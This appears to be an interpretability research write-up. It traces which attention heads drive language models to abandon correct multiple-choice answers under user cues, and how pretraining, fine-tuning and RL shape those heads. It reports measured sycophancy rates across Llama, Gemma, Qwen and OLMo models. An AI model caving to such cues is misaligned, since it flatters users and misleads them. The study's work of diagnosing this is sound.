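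By the end of training, head 13.7 and 18 neurons resembled a default circuit for this one task. Swapping their outputs produced 78% to 89% of the full effect on four kinds of constructed sentence and 82% on sentences from Wikipedia, but only 42% when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Yao and colleagues suspect that the neurons that turn the signal into a verb form work only right after a noun phrase. If so, the head itself may still work in sentences with an adverb.

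Pythia-410M showed similar instability to Pythia-1B. Between step 2,000 and the end of training, the leading head changed in six of ten versions trained from different random seeds, and the set of three leading heads changed in all ten. One version had a setback in training that left its agreement behaviour intact. None of its 12 important neurons from step 50,000 was in the final set, so stable behaviour is poor evidence that the underlying mechanism is stable.

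These results are about grammar and copying, and the heads that respond to cues may have developed differently. Gupta and colleagues tested models only after pretraining, so they can show that the cue heads exist by then, but not when they began responding to cues.

### Caving before post-training

Many researchers have blamed post-training for sycophancy because human raters can prefer answers that agree with them. If post-training created the behaviour, base models, which have only had pretraining, should rarely cave. They do seem to cave less in chat format, but that comparison is misleading because most base models can hardly answer questions in that format.

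Gupta and colleagues therefore also tested base and aligned models on plain text, without user and assistant markers. The table gives caving rates on questions that both versions of a model answered correctly without the cue.

| Model | Base, plain text | Aligned, plain text | Base, chat format | Aligned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 70% | 62% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71% | 25% | 2% | 37% |
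| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 58% | 0% | 48% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51% | 19% | 46% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 25% | 8% | 20% | 15% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33% | 43% | 19% | 77% |

In chat format, post-training seems to increase caving in four of the six models. In plain text, the increase remains only in OLMo-2, and post-training significantly reduces caving in four models. The OLMo-2 increase is not statistically significant when the researchers score the text the model generates instead of the probabilities of the answer letters.

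The plain-text figures are imperfect because, for base models, the letter with the highest probability matched the generated answer on only 56% to 93% of prompts. But scoring the generated answers instead didn't change the direction of any plain-text comparison, so the conclusion that cue-following doesn't require post-training still holds.

Gupta and colleagues report a similar result from Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), who found that base models gave in to simulated peer pressure at least as much as their instruction-tuned versions in 10 of 12 comparisons.

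### Whether base models use the same heads

Post-training might move caving from other heads to the ones found in aligned models. The first test of this reset one whole attention layer at a time to its output without the cue. Resetting the most effective layer removed about half of the caving in both base and aligned models. That layer was the same before and after post-training in three of five models, including Llama-3.1-8B, where it was layer 17, which contains head 17.24. It differed in Gemma-2-2b and Qwen-2.5-7B. The evidence is coarse because a layer contains many heads and some models had few cases of caving to test.

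In the second test, the researchers copied the query and output weights of six heads, three readers and three writers, from the base model into the aligned model. If post-training had taught these heads to follow cues, restoring their old weights should have reduced caving.

The copy made almost no difference to the rate of caving. In the supervised fine-tuned version of Tulu-3-8B, trained from the Llama-3.1-8B base, the rate was 80% before the copy and 81% to 82% after it. Gemma-2-2b was tested only on questions where it caved, so its rate started at 100% and fell to between 95% and 99%. Copying the heads' key and value weights in Tulu-3 gave the same result.

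To test whether copying weights can change behaviour at all, the researchers copied weights from the first 12 layers of the fine-tuned model into the base model. This raised the base model's caving in chat format from 21% to 90%, so the null result means that the difference between base and aligned models doesn't lie in the weights of these six heads. Post-training may well have changed the input to the copied heads, though, since it still comes from the aligned model's other layers.

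In the third and most direct test, Gupta and colleagues patched the heads in the base model itself. They first placed either eight ordinary exchanges between a user and an assistant or three multiple-choice examples before each question. This made the Llama base model answer more questions correctly in chat format and also made it give in to the cue. They then replaced the outputs of the same six heads with their uncued outputs.

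| Heads reset in the Llama-3.1-8B base | Flips reversed after eight exchanges | Flips reversed after three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Three readers and three writers | 53% | 60% |
| Writers only | 48% | 54% |
| Readers only | 2% | 3% |
| Six random heads | 2% | 1% |

The writer heads 15.8, 15.11 and 17.24 therefore already carry about half of these flips before post-training. Some of the questions were also used to select the heads, but that overlap is not enough to explain the large gap between these heads and random ones.

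Heads identified in two studies of related behaviours also appear in both base and tuned models. Gupta and colleagues report that the opinion heads Chen, Ying and colleagues found are common to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and that the heads Pandey identified were present in a base model and persisted across later aligned releases.

This makes it likely that the heads predate post-training, but it doesn't show that they are a circuit for cues. A base model also has to choose between lettered options, so if the heads are a common readout, we would expect them to exist in a base model and survive post-training, regardless of any change in the model's behavior toward users.

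### Two hundred ordinary examples

Gupta and colleagues examined what makes a model follow cues in chat format if the heads already exist. They fine-tuned the Llama base model for 50 updates on 200 general assistant examples that contained no cues. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices.

On questions where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had caved, the three models trained in this way chose the cued option 86% to 94% of the time. The fully fine-tuned Tulu-3 model, trained on 939,000 examples, did so 80% of the time. Resetting the eight heads found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reversed 54% to 73% of the new models' flips, while resetting random sets of heads reversed at most 3%. Training on 200 examples of computer code also led to frequent caving (81% to 91%), and resetting the same eight heads reversed 37% to 58% of those flips.

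The rise may simply mean that the 200 examples taught the model to answer in chat format, which revealed a tendency it already had in plain text. In chat format the base model answered only about 3% of uncued questions correctly, so it had few right answers to abandon. Any training that gets it to answer multiple-choice questions will give it more.

One of the researchers' controls suggests that being able to answer is not enough to make the base model cave. They rewrote the eight exchanges used as context as plain questions and answers, without the chat roles. The base model answered 41 items correctly with either version as context. It caved on 46% of these items after the version with chat roles and on none after the plain version. But the 41 items came from only 11 questions, and the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. The difference was smaller when they repeated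 the test with Gemma-2-2b, at 17% against none.

Another experiment suggests that fine-tuning acts through the input to the heads. At layer 12 of the Llama base model, the researchers added the average difference between the fine-tuned model's residual stream and the base model's on prompts without cues. The base model then chose the cued option on 87% of new items, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned model and 18% for the base model with a random vector of similar length added. All three writers are in later layers, so the added vector could affect them only through their input. It was a crude substitute for training, though, because the altered model answered only 40% of the uncued questions correctly, about half as many as the fine-tuned model.

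### From preference training to reinforcement learning

Post-training usually has several stages. Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 went through supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Next came reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes answers and receives a reward when an automatic check finds them correct, for example on a maths problem.

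Gupta and colleagues compared the checkpoints before and after RL. Susceptibility, the rise in the probability of the cued option, increased in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of the increases were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The increases were small, from 0.01 to 0.12. Susceptibility did not change in Tulu-3-70B, but RL altered that model's weights 45 times less than the 8B model's, so this result is weak evidence about large models.

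Susceptibility rose unevenly across cues during RL. In Tulu-3-8B, susceptibility to a wrong few-shot example rose by 0.13, while susceptibility to a suggested answer rose by only 0.01, which could be chance. In OLMo-2-7B, susceptibility to the distractor fact rose most. If RL had only strengthened one shared route, we might expect similar increases for all cues. Some cues may have had less room to rise, so the uneven increases don't rule out a shared route, but they could also reflect changes that affect one cue more than another.

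To find where the increase comes from, the researchers gave one checkpoint the attention weights that the other produced on the same prompt. They did this for every head in six middle layers, just below the first layer with a reader: layers 10 to 15 in Tulu-3-8B and 12 to 17 in OLMo-2-7B. Everything else ran on the checkpoint's own weights. If S is susceptibility, the share of the difference that the swap moves is

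M = (S_swapped − S_own) / (S_donor − S_own)

For example, suppose susceptibility is 0.40 before RL and 0.46 after it. If the swap raises the earlier checkpoint to 0.44, M is 67%, because the swap reproduces 0.04 of the 0.06 increase. For suggested answers, M was 72% to 73% in Tulu-3 and 61% to 62% in OLMo-2, whichever checkpoint received the other's attention weights. The models still answered uncued questions correctly after the swap.

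RL seems to strengthen cues largely by changing what these layers attend to. The swap doesn't show that RL changes the shared heads in particular, because it covers every head in six layers, and only two of Llama's three listed writers (15.8 and 15.11) fall within the range used for Tulu-3. Swapping only layer 17, which contains the third writer, moved 64% to 68% of the difference. Swapping it together with the middle layers moved 88% to 89%, far less than the sum of their separate effects. We would expect this if layer 17 mostly passes on the change made earlier, since its attention weights depend on what the middle layers have written.

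### The rules that failed

Gupta and colleagues set pass or fail rules for many of these tests in advance, and they list thirteen that were not met. Nine concern how cue-following changes with training or with attention to the cue:

| Test | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swap in the middle layers, first controls | Moves more than twice as much as any control | Fails in Tulu-3, where random sets that included layer 17 moved 63–74% |
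| Swap with two new cues, first run | Both controls stay below 30% | One control in Tulu-3 reached 47% |
| Scaling attention to the cue in all layers | Moves at least 60% in all four cases | 51% in one Tulu-3 case |
| Scaling it in the middle layers only | At least 60% of the effect of scaling all layers | 54% in one OLMo-2 case |
| Scaling it at the reader heads only | Moves at least 60%, with random heads below half of that effect | 36–37% in OLMo-2, nothing in Tulu-3 |
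| Adding a fixed shift to the queries | Moves at least 30% | 23–24% in OLMo-2 |
| Swapping only the values | Moves less than 30% | 33–38% in Tulu-3 |
| Readers' attention to the cued letter, four main cues | Clearly rises after RL | No clear rise in Tulu-3 |
| Scaling attention in the middle layers of base models | Susceptibility rises at every step | Falls at the last step in OLMo-2 |

The other four failures concern strong cues that had already pushed caving close to 100%, retractions in two-turn conversations, reasoning before answering, and models available only through an online interface.

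The first failure in the table matters most for the claim that the middle layers are special. After it, the researchers drew twenty new random sets of six layers for each model, this time leaving out layer 17 in Tulu-3. Every set moved less than 30% of the difference. The result is fairly convincing, but repeating the test on new questions would make it stronger, because the researchers had noticed the role of layer 17 on the same questions they used for the second test.

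In Tulu-3, changing how much the reader heads attend to the cue moved no behaviour towards that of the other checkpoint. This agrees with the patching results, in which resetting the reader heads reversed almost no flips.

### Fixed locations in a model that keeps changing

Some methods locate the components behind a behaviour and then train only those. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, object that this relies on the untested assumption that mechanisms found in a model's current weights can guide future updates to those weights. They argue that the result of any such search is out of date once training continues, and that researchers should instead try to predict where a mechanism will be.

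A developer who located agreement head 15.7 in Pythia-1B at step 5,000 and trained only that head would have been training a component that the model was about to stop using. The cue heads continued to carry many flips after fine-tuning and after consistency training, so an old map of them remained useful. But much of the change in behaviour came from changes in their inputs, so a method that trained only the mapped heads could miss the layers where most of that change took place.

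How well a mechanism survives post-training may also depend on the behaviour it supports. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the direction representing truthfulness was similar in base and post-trained models, while the direction for refusing requests was different. These findings are about directions, so they don't show whether the attention heads changed.

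The type of training could matter too. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* examines how much RL and supervised fine-tuning damage particular circuits in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. It starts from the theory that RL preserves earlier abilities better because it changes the model's outputs less. This theory would fit a final RL stage that adjusts the strength of an existing route, but the cue experiments didn't compare RL with further fine-tuning from the same checkpoint.

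### Separately trained models

The ten versions of Pythia-410M are useful for testing stability across models because they share one architecture and one task. At the end of training, their leading agreement heads were ten different heads in seven layers, all between layers 16 and 23 (the last). Their scores ranged from 32% to 88%. Head numbers within a layer are arbitrary, but the differences in layer and score are meaningful. One version relied mainly on a single head, while in another no head had that much influence. On average, the leading head was about 83% of the way through the model, so its approximate depth is more repeatable than its exact location.

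Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared heads without choosing a task. They trained 26 kinds of small GPT-style model, with 2 to 12 layers, from between 5 and 50 random starting points each. For each head in one model, they looked for the head in the same layer of another model with the most similar attention pattern. The stability of head h is

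S_h = average over the other models of max_j sim(h, j)

where j runs over the heads in that layer, and sim is the cosine similarity of the two heads' attention weights, averaged over 100 prompts. A value of 1 means that every other model has a head with the same pattern.

In an eight-layer model, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. The dip in the middle layers was larger in deeper models, and stability also fell as prompts became longer. This is a concern for the cue circuit, since many of its heads are in middle layers and multiple-choice prompts are much longer than the 5- to 50-token prompts tested.

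However, the measure makes layers look more stable when their heads are alike. If all eight heads in a layer attend in nearly the same way, almost any of them will be a good match for a head in another model. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers resemble their neighbours, while those in the middle are more distinct. Part of the dip may therefore arise only because distinctive heads are harder to match. Heads with similar attention patterns also may not have similar effects on the answer.

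Switching to an optimizer with decoupled weight decay, which slightly shrinks the weights at every update, made heads more stable in the deeper models and barely changed performance. Some of the variation between models may therefore come from training settings rather than the task.

The residual stream also looked more stable than the heads, which would help explain how models with different heads reach the same answers. But the researchers used a different similarity measure for the stream, so the two sets of figures aren't on the same scale.

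Models from different families differ in more than random initialization, and even the depth of their cue heads is only roughly similar. The strongest cue heads in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B are in layers 17 and 18 of 32, a little over halfway through. In Qwen-2.5-7B the listed writers are in layers 24 and 26 of 28, close to the output, although they come from the additional search of later layers. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-14B have no single main writer, and resetting the top eight heads reverses far fewer flips in Qwen-2.5-14B than in Llama.

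Heads of the same type can also have opposite effects in different models. In GPT-2 small, the Negative Name Movers lower the logit of the correct name, which makes the model worse at IOI. Tigges and colleagues found heads in the Pythia models that suppress repeated words in the same way, but these heads mostly lower the logit of the wrong name, which helps. Removing heads of this type would therefore improve GPT-2 small's answers but harm those of the Pythia models.
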